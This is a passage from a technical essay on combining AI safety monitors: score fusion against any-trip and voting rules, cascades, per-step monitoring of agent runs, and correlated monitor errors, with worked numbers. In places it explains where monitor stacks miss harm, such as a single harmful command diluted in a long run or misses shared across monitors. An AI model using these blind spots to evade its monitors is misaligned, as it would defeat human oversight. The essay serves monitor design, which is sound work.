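Here sᵢ is the score from monitor i, and fᵢ gives the probability of that score for each kind of case. This rule is the ideal form of score fusion, and no verdict rule can beat it at the same false positive rate. The monitors compute their verdicts from the scores, so every verdict rule is also a rule about scores, and the lemma applies to it.

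The size of the advantage depends on the monitors. Suppose that each of three independent monitors gives scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless cases and on 2 for harmful ones. The log-likelihood ratio of a score s is then

ln [ exp(−(s − 2)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) ] = 2s − 2

The total for three monitors is 2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − 6, so the best rule adds the scores and compares the sum with a threshold. If the monitors differed in quality, with harmful cases centered on dᵢ, each score would have weight dᵢ. The table compares this rule with verdict fusion. Every rule has a total false positive rate of 1%, and verdict fusion uses the same threshold for all three monitors.

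| Rule | False positive rate of each monitor | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 37% |
| Any-trip | 0.33% | 56% |
| All-must-agree | 21.5% | 70% |
| 2-of-3 vote | 5.9% | 74% |
| Score fusion | no separate thresholds | 87% |

Two cases show why any-trip and score fusion differ. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, the any-trip rule needs a threshold of 2.71 on each monitor. A case that scores 2.5 on all three monitors raises no alarm, although these scores are about 8,100 times as probable for a harmful case as for a harmless one. A case that scores 2.8, 0 and 0 raises an alarm, although these scores are more probable for a harmless case.

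Thresholding treats all scores on the same side of the threshold alike. Every alarm here has a likelihood ratio of 71, although a score of 2.8 has a ratio of 37 and a score of 5 has a ratio of about 3,000. Silence has a ratio of 0.76, although a score of 2.7, which raises no alarm, has a ratio of 30. Verdict fusion cannot recover these differences, even with optimal weights.

*Hardware Complexity of Binary Distributed Detection Systems with Isolated Local Bayesian Detectors* expresses the loss as the number of extra detectors needed to make up for it. In the bell-curve example, four monitors that report only verdicts catch at most 85% under a k-of-4 vote with a common threshold. It would take five to catch more than three monitors that report scores.

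The example favors score fusion because the monitors are independent, the operator knows the likelihood ratios exactly, and every monitor responds to every kind of harmful case, which specialist monitors don't do. Score fusion's detection advantage also shrinks when the operator can accept more false alarms. At a total false positive rate of 10%, any-trip catches 92% of harmful cases and score fusion catches 98.5%.

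Most of the advantage may be available without full scores. In his survey *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis reports that detectors limited to four or five messages sometimes perform very close to a system that pools all the data. Such a detector uses thresholds to divide its likelihood ratio into bands, one per message. Qwen3Guard's three labels are messages of this kind. An operator who counts "controversial" as safe or unsafe merges two bands, although the fusion rule could give each label its own likelihood ratio.

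Sensor engineers knew that verdicts lose information but had good reasons to use them. Akofor (2016), in *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection*, notes that compressed data carry less information than raw data but are easier to store, transfer and interpret. According to Abdelkader and colleagues, wireless sensors usually send compressed decisions instead of their observations because they have little power and bandwidth. AI monitors that run in a data center don't face this limit, since a score is only a few bytes. An operator who has the scores but fuses only the verdicts therefore loses information and saves little bandwidth.

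### Choosing the thresholds together

Chair and Varshney took the detectors' thresholds as given. Five years earlier, Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, had studied how detectors working as a team should set their thresholds, but they did not design a fusion rule. According to Tsitsiklis, they proved for two conditionally independent detectors that each should compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold, and later researchers extended the result to more detectors. These thresholds are difficult to choose because the best one for each detector depends on the others' thresholds and on the fusion rule.

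The any-trip rule makes this dependence easy to see. An alarm from one monitor changes the outcome only if all the others are silent, and their silence is already evidence of harmlessness. The monitor should therefore demand stronger evidence than it would if it were working alone. With two monitors, monitor 1 should raise an alarm only when

L₁ > τ × (1 − F₂) / (1 − D₂)

The fraction on the right is greater than 1 for any monitor better than chance. It also grows with D₂, so monitor 1's threshold should rise as monitor 2 gets better.

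The three bell-curve monitors illustrate the effect of ignoring this. With τ = 10, a monitor working alone should raise an alarm at scores above 2.15. If all three keep that threshold under the any-trip rule, they catch 82% of harmful cases with a false positive rate of 4.6%. The best common threshold is 2.51, which catches 66% with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The higher threshold is better because it lowers the false positive rate by 2.8 points, and each of those points counts ten times as much as one of the 16 points of detection lost.

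The all-must-agree rule has the opposite effect. An alarm matters only when every other monitor has also raised one, so each monitor can have a much lower alarm threshold. In the table above, each monitor under this rule flags 21.5% of harmless cases, which would be unacceptable if it blocked requests by itself. Tsitsiklis warns that the best messages may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". A team that tests each monitor separately and requires a low false positive rate from each has in effect ruled out the best forms of voting.

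Even identical detectors may need different thresholds. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives an example with two detectors that each observe a value of 1, 2 or 3. In monitoring terms, a harmless case produces a 1 with probability 4/5 and a 2 with probability 1/5, but never a 3. A harmful case produces each value with probability 1/3. Half of all cases are harmful, and the aim is to minimize errors. A sensitive setting raises an alarm at 2 or 3, and a strict setting only at 3.

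| Arrangement | Share of cases decided wrongly |
|---|---|
| One monitor alone, sensitive | 26.7% |
| One monitor alone, strict | 33.3% |
| Two monitors, both sensitive | 23.6% |
| Two monitors, both strict | 22.2% |
| Two monitors, one sensitive and one strict | 21.1% |

Any-trip is the best fusion rule for all three pairs, so the differences between the pairs come only from their thresholds. A monitor working alone should use the sensitive setting, but a pair in which both monitors use it is the worst of the three.

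The losses in this example are small, and other results suggest that they often are. *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* (Irving and Tsitsiklis, 1992) proves that two independent detectors with bell-curve observations lose nothing by using the same rule. The survey reports numerical experiments in which identical detectors lost little or nothing by sharing a threshold. The 1987 report by Tsitsiklis proves that for two hypotheses, such as harmful and harmless, the probability of error falls exponentially as identical detectors are added, and that a common threshold achieves the fastest possible rate of decline in the limit of many detectors.

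A common threshold also makes the problem far easier to solve. With different thresholds, calculating the error rate of n detectors requires adding up 2ⁿ terms, one for each pattern of alarms. If identical detectors share a threshold, only the number of alarms matters, so there are n + 1 terms and the best fusion rule is a k-of-n vote. These results have limited use for AI safety, because a guard classifier, a probe and a prompted model aren't identical detectors.

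The common threshold still has to be chosen for how well the detectors perform together. In the 1987 report, Tsitsiklis constructs a case in which the miss rate falls more slowly than it could as detectors are added, by a factor that can be arbitrarily large. Each detector in this case follows a seemingly natural rule and reports whichever hypothesis makes its own observation more probable. If the factor were 100, the operator would need about 100 times as many detectors to reach the same very low miss rate.

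When detectors differ, the usual method is to adjust one threshold at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single adjustment reduces the expected loss from errors. No step can increase this loss, but the method can stop at a point where changing two thresholds at once would still reduce it. Tsitsiklis says in the survey that the method works well in practice.

However, it fails if the operator requires a fixed total false positive rate, because moving one threshold changes the total. The operator can instead choose a weight w for the false positive rate, find the best thresholds for that weight, and then vary w until the total reaches the required rate. Karne's procedure, which keeps the two monitors' rates equal, is simpler because it leaves only one number to adjust.

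Score fusion avoids the problem of choosing a threshold for each monitor. The operator sets one threshold on the combined score, using only harmless traffic, but must also estimate the likelihood ratio of each monitor's score.

### Monitors that run in sequence

The rules so far assume that all the monitors report at once, but in a cascade they report in sequence. The sequential probability ratio test is the version of the likelihood ratio test for this case. Tsitsiklis describes a decision-maker who receives new reports at each step and is penalized for waiting. The best policy is to update a likelihood ratio as reports arrive and compare it with two thresholds. The decision-maker declares the target present if the ratio is above the upper threshold, declares it absent if the ratio is below the lower one, and otherwise waits for more evidence.

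The cascade built around the Gemini probe has the same two thresholds, but the prompted model alone decides the cases that fall between them. Detection theory prescribes adding the probe's log-likelihood ratio to the prompted model's. A case just below the upper threshold would then need less evidence from the prompted model to be flagged than a case just above the lower one.

Passing on only a verdict can make a long chain of detectors less accurate. For two detectors, Tsitsiklis shows that a chain, in which the second detector sees the first one's message as well as its own observation, is at least as good as sending two messages to a separate decision-maker. With many detectors, the separate decision-maker is usually better. If each detector in the chain passes on a single yes or no, and there is a limit to how strong any one observation can be as evidence, the probability of error never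 falls below a certain level, however long the chain. This is because a single yes or no can't carry the accumulated evidence the way a running total can.

The same arithmetic could apply to a monitor that checks every step of an agent's work. Adding the log-likelihood ratios across steps would let many unsuspicious steps outweigh one mild alarm, so fewer false alarms would accumulate in long runs. This makes sense if a harmful run tends to look suspicious at many steps. But if the harm lies in a single command of a 200-step run, the other 199 steps provide little evidence about it, and a sum that counts them as evidence of harmlessness could hide the alarm on that command.

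## When is the any-trip rule the best choice?

The any-trip rule is the best choice when one monitor's alarm justifies action even if no other monitor raises one. This may be because missing the harm would be so serious that weak evidence is enough, or because the other monitors can't detect that kind of harm. The others may also be enforcing a different policy, which makes their lack of an alarm irrelevant.

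### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

Let π be the base rate, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. After the monitors produce report y, the operator should act if passing the case has the higher expected cost:

P(harmful | y) × C_M > P(harmless | y) × C_F

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is harmful are L(y) × π / (1 − π). The condition therefore becomes

C_M / C_F > (1 − π) / (π × L(y))

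The any-trip rule acts on every pattern that contains an alarm, so it is right only if the condition holds for the weakest one. If the monitors are conditionally independent and better than chance, the weakest pattern is a lone alarm, because each further alarm raises the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio for a lone alarm from monitor i is Dᵢ / Fᵢ multiplied by (1 − Dⱼ) / (1 − Fⱼ) for every other monitor j.

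There is also an upper limit. If a miss is costly enough, the operator should act even when no monitor raises an alarm, which means blocking everything. For monitors A, B and C in the earlier example, the lone alarm from C has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 and complete silence has one of 0.043. The any-trip rule is then the best verdict rule when the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms, lies between these limits:

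| Base rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 210 |
| 1 in 100 | 120 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 | 230,000 |

Whether a ratio of 12,000 is reasonable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes to check, the operator must consider a miss worse than 400 hours of review. That seems reasonable if the miss is help with a biological weapon, but not if it is a rude joke. If an alarm blocks a paying customer's request, the ratio is harder to defend.

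Adding good monitors makes the condition for using the any-trip rule stricter. Suppose that each monitor detects 80% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one case in 10,000 is harmful. With a single monitor, acting on an alarm is justified if a miss is worse than 125 false alarms. When only one of several monitors raises an alarm, that threshold rises to 620 false alarms with two monitors, 3,100 with three and 75,000 with five. The threshold rises because each silent monitor divides the likelihood ratio by about five, so a lone alarm among five monitors has a ratio of only 0.13.

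These limits assume fixed thresholds, and they fall if the operator makes the thresholds stricter.

### When only one monitor can detect the harm

A monitor's silence is much weaker evidence of safety if the monitor would probably have missed the harm anyway. A generalist monitor responds to every kind of harm, while a specialist responds to only one. Suppose five specialists cover five equally common kinds of harm, and each detects 80% of its own kind and flags 1% of everything else, harmful or not. A lone alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 16, compared with 0.13 for the five generalists. Acting on the specialist's alarm is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about 620 false alarms.

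The same difference appears when the monitors output scores. Suppose five independent scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless cases, and the overall false positive rate is set at 1%. The any-trip rule then flags a case if any score exceeds 2.88, and score fusion by a plain sum flags it if the sum exceeds 5.20.

| Effect of a harmful case | Any-trip detects | Sum detects |
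|---|---|---|
| All five scores rise by 1 | 14% | 46% |
| One score rises by 3 | 55% | 16% |

When every score rises by 1, the total rises by 5, which brings it close to its threshold on average, while each single score stays far below 2.88. When one score rises by 3, it exceeds 2.88 more than half the time, but the total rises by only 3, and random variation in the other four scores often hides the increase.

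The sum does badly in the second row because it is the wrong form of score fusion for specialists. If the operator knew that monitor i was the one that responds, and that its score rises by d, the likelihood ratio would be exp(d·sᵢ − d²/2). When any of the n monitors is equally likely to be the one, the likelihood ratio is the average of these:

L = (1/n) Σ exp(d·sᵢ − d²/2)

Ranking cases by L is the same as ranking them by

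m = (1/d) ln Σ exp(d·sᵢ)

This is a smooth maximum, which is always higher than the highest score, but by no more than (ln n)/d, or 0.54 for five monitors and d = 3. The exponential makes the highest score dominate. Scores of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give m = 3.00, while five scores of 2.5 give m = 3.04, so the two cases rate as almost equally suspicious. With a plain sum, they would score 3 and 12.5.

The smooth maximum is the best possible rule for these specialists, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detects less than one percentage point more than the any-trip rule. An operator who uses the any-trip rule here therefore loses almost nothing. (If d is very small, the smooth maximum ranks cases nearly as the sum does, but then no rule detects much.)

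Real monitors probably fall between the two extremes, with some harms raising one score and others raising several. The operator can then compute a likelihood ratio for each possible set of responding monitors and average these ratios, weighted by how common each set is. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009) studies the general version of this problem and notes that a test based on the maximum is often easier to compute than the optimal test. With five monitors there are only 31 possible sets, so the average is easy to compute, but it is hard to know how common each set is.

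### Sparse and dense signals

Statisticians faced the same choice when combining results from separate experiments. They usually express each result as a p-value, which for a monitor is the share of harmless cases that score at least as high as the case in question. In 1931, Tippett proposed acting on the smallest p-value, which is the any-trip rule with the same false positive rate for every monitor. Stouffer's method adds bell-curve scores, and Fisher's adds the logarithms of the p-values.

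Birnbaum (1954) showed in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance* that no single method of combining tests is always best, so the choice must depend on the tests being combined. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) report in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* that he also showed any method is optimal in some situation, provided that a smaller p-value always counts as stronger evidence. They then identified that situation for each common method.

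Heard and Rubin-Delanchy found that Tippett's method, which uses the smallest p-value, is optimal in a strange situation. One test gives a surprisingly small p-value, and the others behave as they would for a harmless case, except that none can give a smaller p-value than the first. They conclude that the method "seems very difficult to justify in practice". That conclusion is too strong for specialist monitors. The any-trip rule isn't exactly optimal for the five specialists above, but it comes within a percentage point of the optimum, and Heard and Rubin-Delanchy accept near-optimality as a reason to use the other methods.

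However, their simulations also show that general-purpose methods can miss some effects. In one set, every test responded to the effect by producing smaller values than expected, and Tippett's method was practically unable to detect it. Fisher's method, though often a reasonable compromise, also performed poorly. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) quotes Birnbaum's judgment that, for most of the problems he considered, Fisher's method had "somewhat more uniform sensitivity".

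Later work asked how many scores must respond before a sum becomes better than a maximum. Statisticians call a signal sparse if it affects few of the scores and dense if it affects many. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the early detection of a biological attack as an example of a sparse signal, since at first only a few places would report slightly more of a symptom. In the limit of a large number n of independent bell-curve scores, the results are:

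| Scores that respond | What works |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about n^(1/4) | The maximum detects every signal that the likelihood ratio test can |
| Between about n^(1/4) and √n | The maximum misses some detectable signals, and Fisher's sum fails |
| More than about √n | A sum of squared scores is close to optimal |

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) is the source of the last row. It also compares how large a rise in a single score each method needs to detect it. The sum of squares needs a rise of about n^(1/4), and the maximum needs about √(2 ln n). For a million scores, these are 32 and 5.3. For five scores, they are 1.5 and 1.8, so such formulas can settle little about a small stack.

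They are more relevant to an agent's run. Five monitors that each check 200 steps produce 1,000 scores, for which n^(1/4) is about 6 and √n is about 32. The any-trip rule is close to the best choice if a harmful run raises only a few scores, as when the harm lies in a single command, but adding up the evidence should work better if the run raises 50. These figures are rough, because 1,000 is not a very large number here and successive steps are not independent.

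Suspicious steps may also come one after another. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) compares two tests for a signal in an unknown stretch of a sequence, one using the highest likelihood ratio over all possible stretches and the other using the average. The highest is optimal only for the shortest signals. By the paper's formula, a signal covering 14 of 200 steps would have to be about 1.4 times as strong for this test to detect it as for an optimal test. The average is optimal for long signals. This is a reason to prefer a smooth maximum to a strict one when the length of the harmful episode is unknown.

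For the middle row of the table, Donoho and Jin propose higher criticism, a method based on an idea from the statistician John Tukey. Tukey gave the example of a psychologist who found 11 of 250 tests significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels. It counts the p-values below each level, subtracts the number expected by chance, and uses the largest excess after allowing for random variation. This is like running many k-of-n votes at once, each with its own threshold.

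Higher criticism detects signals wherever the likelihood ratio test can, and it doesn't require knowing how many scores respond or how strongly. But this guarantee may require huge numbers of scores, so the method isn't practical for combining five monitors. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples, even with ten billion scores, the expected excess from a real signal is smaller than the typical largest excess from chance.

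### When monitors enforce different policies

A likelihood ratio compares harmful cases with harmless ones, so it needs a single definition of "harmful", which monitors in the same stack may not share. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on pairs of cases with the same harmful request, where the protected model complies in one and refuses in the other. A monitor that looks for users with harmful aims has good reason to flag both cases, while one that looks for harmful assistance should flag only the first. The two guard models in the benchmark did score the refusal itself as safe.

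The benchmark also shows that a monitor can rank cases well and still flag cases the operator doesn't want flagged. One monitor designed to judge actions scored the compliance above the refusal in 561 of 582 pairs and tied on the other 21, but at its threshold it still flagged 79% of the refused cases. These flags are all false alarms if the operator regards a refused request as harmless, but they are correct if the operator wants to find users who keep asking for help with attacks.

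The problem is clearer when the policies are unrelated. Suppose one monitor looks for leaked credit card numbers and another for hate speech. A low score from the first is no evidence against hate speech, but adding the scores would let it cancel a high score from the second. The any-trip rule avoids this mistake because it checks each policy separately and acts if any monitor raises an alarm.

A combined number can still make sense if the operator can only block or pass a reply. If a reply has a 30% chance of leaking private data and an independent 30% chance of giving prohibited medical advice, it has a 51% chance of breaking at least one policy, and the operator could reasonably act on that figure. However, this calculation differs from adding log-likelihood ratios, and it stops being useful when different violations call for different responses. Masking a card number or offering a helpline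 is sometimes better than blocking, but the operator can't tell which to do from a 51% chance of "some violation".

The operator can still fuse scores within a policy. If three monitors all detect hate speech, their scores are evidence about the same question, so the operator can fuse them before applying the any-trip rule across policies. Each policy can then have its own threshold, based on how bad it is to miss a violation of that policy. False alarms from different policies still add up, so the operator must divide the total allowed false positive rate among the policies.

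### Voting as a middle course

A k-of-n vote with k between 1 and n requires some agreement but not a response from every monitor. The next table again uses five bell-curve scores and a total false positive rate of 1%. Here each responding monitor's score rises by 2.

| Monitors that respond | Any-trip | 2-of-5 vote | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7% | 8% |
| 2 | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 47% | 61% | 64% |
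| 4 | 57% | 78% | 89% |
| 5 | 65% | 88% | 98% |

The two-alarm vote is best only when two monitors respond, and then by a small margin. But it stays fairly close to the better of score fusion and the any-trip rule whenever two or more respond. It fails when the monitors are true specialists, because only one can detect the harm and a second alarm can come only by chance.

Industrial engineers have long used such votes in systems that automatically shut down a process at a chemical plant or oil platform when sensors detect a danger such as excessive pressure. A 1oo2 ("one out of two") system shuts down the process when either of two sensors signals danger, and a 2oo3 system does so when at least two of three signal it. Failing to shut down when necessary is called a missed trip, and shutting down without cause is called a spurious trip.

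Lundteigen and Rausand derive the standard formulas for missed trips in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. Suppose each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour. These faults stop it from responding, and engineers find and repair them only at tests every τ hours. At time t after a test, a sensor has a hidden fault with probability about λt, which averages λτ/2 over the interval between tests. A 1oo2 system misses a trip only if both sensors have failed, which has probability of about (λt)², or (λτ)²/3 on average. A 2oo3 system misses a trip if any two sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so the average probability is about three times as high, or (λτ)².

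Let s be the rate at which each sensor gives a false shutdown signal and r the average repair time. Either sensor can trip a 1oo2 system, so its spurious trip rate is 2s. For a 2oo3 system to trip, one of the three sensors must fail, at a rate of 3s, and one of the other two must then fail before engineers repair the first, with a probability of about 2sr. The spurious trip rate is therefore about 6s²r, which matches the general formula in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

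The worked example in Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) fits these formulas if λτ is 0.066, the rates are per hour and a repair takes 72 hours.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | Result | Spurious trips | Result per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 3.3% | s | 4.5 |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 0.14% | 2s | 9.0 |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 6.6% | 2s²r | 0.0029 |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 0.43% | 6s²r | 0.0087 |

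Compared with 1oo2, the 2oo3 system misses three times as many trips but has about 1,000 times fewer spurious ones. It is better than a single sensor on both counts. Kenexis recommends a single sensor if it meets the plant's targets, 1oo2 if the plant needs more safety and can tolerate more spurious trips, and 2oo3 if it can't tolerate them. In figures from GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, 2oo3 again misses about three times as many trips as 1oo2 but has only about 30 times fewer spurious ones. The formulas above assume independent faults, and the full versions in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) add terms for common-cause failures.

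AI monitors make mistakes far more often than these sensors break, so the same votes give less dramatic results. Suppose independent monitors each detect 80% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones, and 100 requests in a million are harmful. Two monitors under the any-trip rule would catch 96 of the harmful requests and raise about 19,900 false alarms. A 2-of-3 vote would catch about 90 and raise about 300. The vote is the better choice unless a miss is worse than roughly 3,100 false alarms.

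Industrial engineers also have reasons to avoid false alarms, even though they class a spurious trip as a "safe" failure. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that unnecessary shutdowns reduce production, strain equipment and make operators trust the system less. Restarting the plant can be dangerous, and an airbag that opens while someone is driving is a hazard. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through changing a database could do more damage than letting it finish. Anyone applying the any-trip condition should include such harm in the damage from a false alarm.

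Voting works in these plants because the sensors are redundant. One of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples has four pressure transmitters, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. The transmitters all measure pressure, so a real danger should affect all four. A guard classifier, a probe and a prompted model are redundant in this way only when all three can detect the harm in question.

A vote also needs less data than weighted fusion. Sriranga, Nagananda and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, consider sensors scattered at random around a possible target. The Chair–Varshney weights require each sensor's detection rate, which depends on its unknown distance from the target. The usual solution is to count the alarms and compare the count with a threshold, which engineers can set from the false positive rates alone. Operators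 of AI monitors can set thresholds for a vote in the same way. Choosing k is harder because it depends on how many monitors usually respond to a harmful case, and operators can't learn that from harmless traffic.

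## What changes when monitors make the same mistakes?

Most of the calculations so far assume conditional independence, meaning that among harmful cases, and likewise among harmless ones, one monitor's mistakes don't help predict another's. Real monitors often make the same mistakes. Under the any-trip rule, shared misses let more harmful cases through than independent misses would, while shared false alarms result in fewer harmless cases being flagged.

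### Shared misses and shared false alarms

Suppose that two monitors make one kind of mistake, such as a miss, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that both make it on the same case is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the monitors' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the monitors make them on exactly the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed use this identity to calculate how often two safeguards fail on the same input. The product p₁p₂ is the rate under independence, and the other term adjusts it for the correlation.

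The operator has to apply the formula separately to harmful and harmless cases, because ρ may differ between them. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones. If their misses are independent, 4% of harmful cases get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between misses raises this to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The same correlation between false alarms raises the share of harmless cases that both flag from 0.01% to about 0.5%. A shared false alarm counts only once under the any-trip rule, so the rule's false positive rate falls from 1.99% to about 1.5%.

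| Mistakes with correlation 0.5 | Any-trip detection rate | Any-trip false positive rate | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Likelihood ratio of a lone alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.99% | 6,400 | 16 |
| Misses | 88% | 1.99% | 7,200 | 8 |
| False alarms | 96% | 1.5% | 127 | 32 |
| Both | 88% | 1.5% | 143 | 16 |

Shared misses make a lone alarm weaker evidence of harm, because fewer harmful cases trigger just one monitor. Shared false alarms make it stronger evidence, because fewer harmless cases trigger just one monitor. Shared false alarms therefore favor the any-trip rule, and shared misses count against it. In this example, the monitors are equally good and their misses are as correlated as their false alarms, so the two effects on a lone alarm cancel.

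A second monitor helps less when it tends to miss the same cases as the first, but it still helps. In this example, the first monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful cases. A second monitor with the same miss rate would catch 16 of those 20 if its misses were independent of the first's, and 8 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A fusion rule that assumes independence counts each monitor's evidence in full, even if two monitors provide the same evidence. In the extreme case, the monitors are copies of each other. Suppose the operator buys three products that all turn out to run monitor C from the earlier example, whose alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10. The Chair–Varshney rule would give an alarm from C a likelihood ratio of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, although the extra copies provide no new information.

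With the other two monitors unchanged and a threshold of τ = 10, the consequences are:

| | C counted once | C counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated ratio when only A alarms | 17, flag | 4.8, pass |
| Calculated ratio when only C alarms | 0.82, pass | 82, flag |
| Detection rate | 86% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 5.0% |

The weakest monitor now outvotes the two better ones, and the stack gets worse on both measures. The any-trip rule doesn't have this problem. The copies alarm on the same cases as the original, so the stack flags exactly what it flagged before. (An operator who divides a false positive budget equally among the monitors would still waste part of it on the copies.)

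Score fusion can also count the same evidence twice, but how much this matters depends on how the monitors differ. Suppose n equally good monitors have bell-curve scores, and every pair has correlation ρ on both harmful and harmless cases. Adding their scores still ranks the cases correctly. But a log-likelihood ratio calculated as if the monitors were independent is too large by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so any probability the operator derives from it will be too extreme. A threshold chosen on harmless traffic avoids this error because it depends only on the ranking.

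However, fusion helps less. The next table uses the three bell-curve monitors from earlier, whose scores rise by 2 on harmful cases, again at a total false positive rate of 1%.

| Correlation between scores | Any-trip detects | Score fusion detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 55% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |

A correlation of 0.5 cuts score fusion's lead from 31 percentage points to 9. At a correlation of 1, three monitors are no better than one.

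When the monitors differ in quality, ignoring the correlation can also make the combined score worse at ranking cases. Suppose a strong monitor's score rises by 2 standard deviations on harmful cases, a weak one's rises by 0.5, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, the strong monitor alone detects 37% of harmful cases. Weighting the scores 2 to 0.5, the best ratio for independent monitors, lowers this to 32%. The best ratio here is 3.5 to −1, which detects 40%. The weak monitor's score carries little signal but shares noise with the strong one's, so subtracting it removes some of that noise.

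### When an alarm is evidence of harmlessness

The same thing can happen with verdicts. Barreno and colleagues constructed two examples in which both monitors are better than chance but the any-trip rule is not on the best ROC curve. The table shows how often each pattern of alarms occurs.

| Monitors in alarm | Example 1: harmful | Example 1: harmless | Likelihood ratio | Example 2: harmful | Example 2: harmless | Likelihood ratio |
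|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Only monitor 1 | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Only monitor 2 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Neither | 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 20% | 10% | 2 |

In Example 1, monitor 2 flags 42.5% of harmful cases and 40% of harmless ones, so its alarm seems to be slight evidence of harm. But among the cases monitor 1 flags, monitor 2 flags 46% of the harmful ones and 50% of the harmless ones. Among the cases monitor 1 passes, the figures are 33% and 37.5%. Once the operator knows monitor 1's verdict, an alarm from monitor 2 is evidence that the case is harmless. It looked like evidence of harm only because monitor 2 tends to flag the same cases as monitor 1.

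The best rules for Example 1 are to flag when only monitor 1 alarms (37.5% detection at a 10% false positive rate), to follow monitor 1 and ignore monitor 2 (70% at 20%), or to flag everything except cases where only monitor 2 alarms (90% at 70%). The any-trip rule detects 80% at a 50% false positive rate. Following monitor 1 and also flagging a random 60% of the cases where neither monitor alarms would detect 82% at the same false positive rate.

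In Example 2, agreement between the monitors is a sign of harm. Flagging every case where they agree, even if neither raises an alarm, detects 70% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of 20%. The any-trip rule flags 80% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

Some of these rules flag a case with no alarms but pass one with an alarm, which a weighted vote with positive weights can never do. Such votes therefore can't produce the whole best curve in either example, though they can be optimal at single points on it. For instance, all-must-agree is the best rule for Example 2 at a false positive rate of 10%.

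These distributions are invented, and it would be strange if the absence of alarms from two real monitors were evidence of harm. Example 1 is more plausible because it needs only a weak monitor whose alarms tend to coincide with a better one's. Barreno and colleagues also describe a case where combining verdicts achieves nothing, in which a strict monitor flags only cases that a looser one also flags. This happens, for example, when both apply thresholds to the same score. Any-trip then gives the same verdicts as the looser monitor, and all-must-agree gives the same verdicts as the stricter one.

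### Fusion rules for dependent monitors

Engineers began to extend the Chair–Varshney rule to dependent detectors soon after its publication. In *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions*, Drakopoulos and Lee (1991) derived the rule with the highest detection rate for a given false positive rate when the detectors' verdicts are correlated. In a case where one number describes all the correlation, they found that the system performed worse and gained less from additional detectors as that number rose.

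*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* expresses the optimal rule through correlation coefficients. It starts from a standard expansion for the probability of a pattern of verdicts:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Π P(yᵢ) × [1 + Σ ρᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ + Σ ρᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖ + …]

Here zᵢ is monitor i's verdict (1 or 0) minus its average, all divided by its standard deviation. The coefficients ρᵢⱼ describe pairs of monitors, ρᵢⱼₖ describe groups of three, and so on. The operator evaluates the expression once for harmful cases and once for harmless ones, then takes the ratio. If every coefficient is zero, the bracketed expression equals 1 and the result is the Chair–Varshney rule.

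For two alarms from the monitors that miss 20% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones, with all correlations at 0.5, the bracketed term is 1.125 for harmful cases and 50.5 for harmless ones. This lowers the likelihood ratio by a factor of 45, from 6,400 to the 143 in the table above. If the two monitors are identical, the ratio falls to 80, the same as for one monitor alone.

The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of monitors. Five monitors need 26 each for harmful and harmless cases, and ten need 1,013 each. Keeping only the pairwise coefficients may lose important information. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of harmful cases and every pair has a correlation of zero. If the monitors were fully independent, all three would miss 0.8% of harmful cases together, but the pairwise figures are consistent with anything from 0 to 4%.

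For scores, the usual tool is a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from how each one behaves alone. By a result called Sklar's theorem, the joint distribution of any set of scores has the form

F(s₁, …, sₙ) = C(F₁(s₁), …, Fₙ(sₙ))

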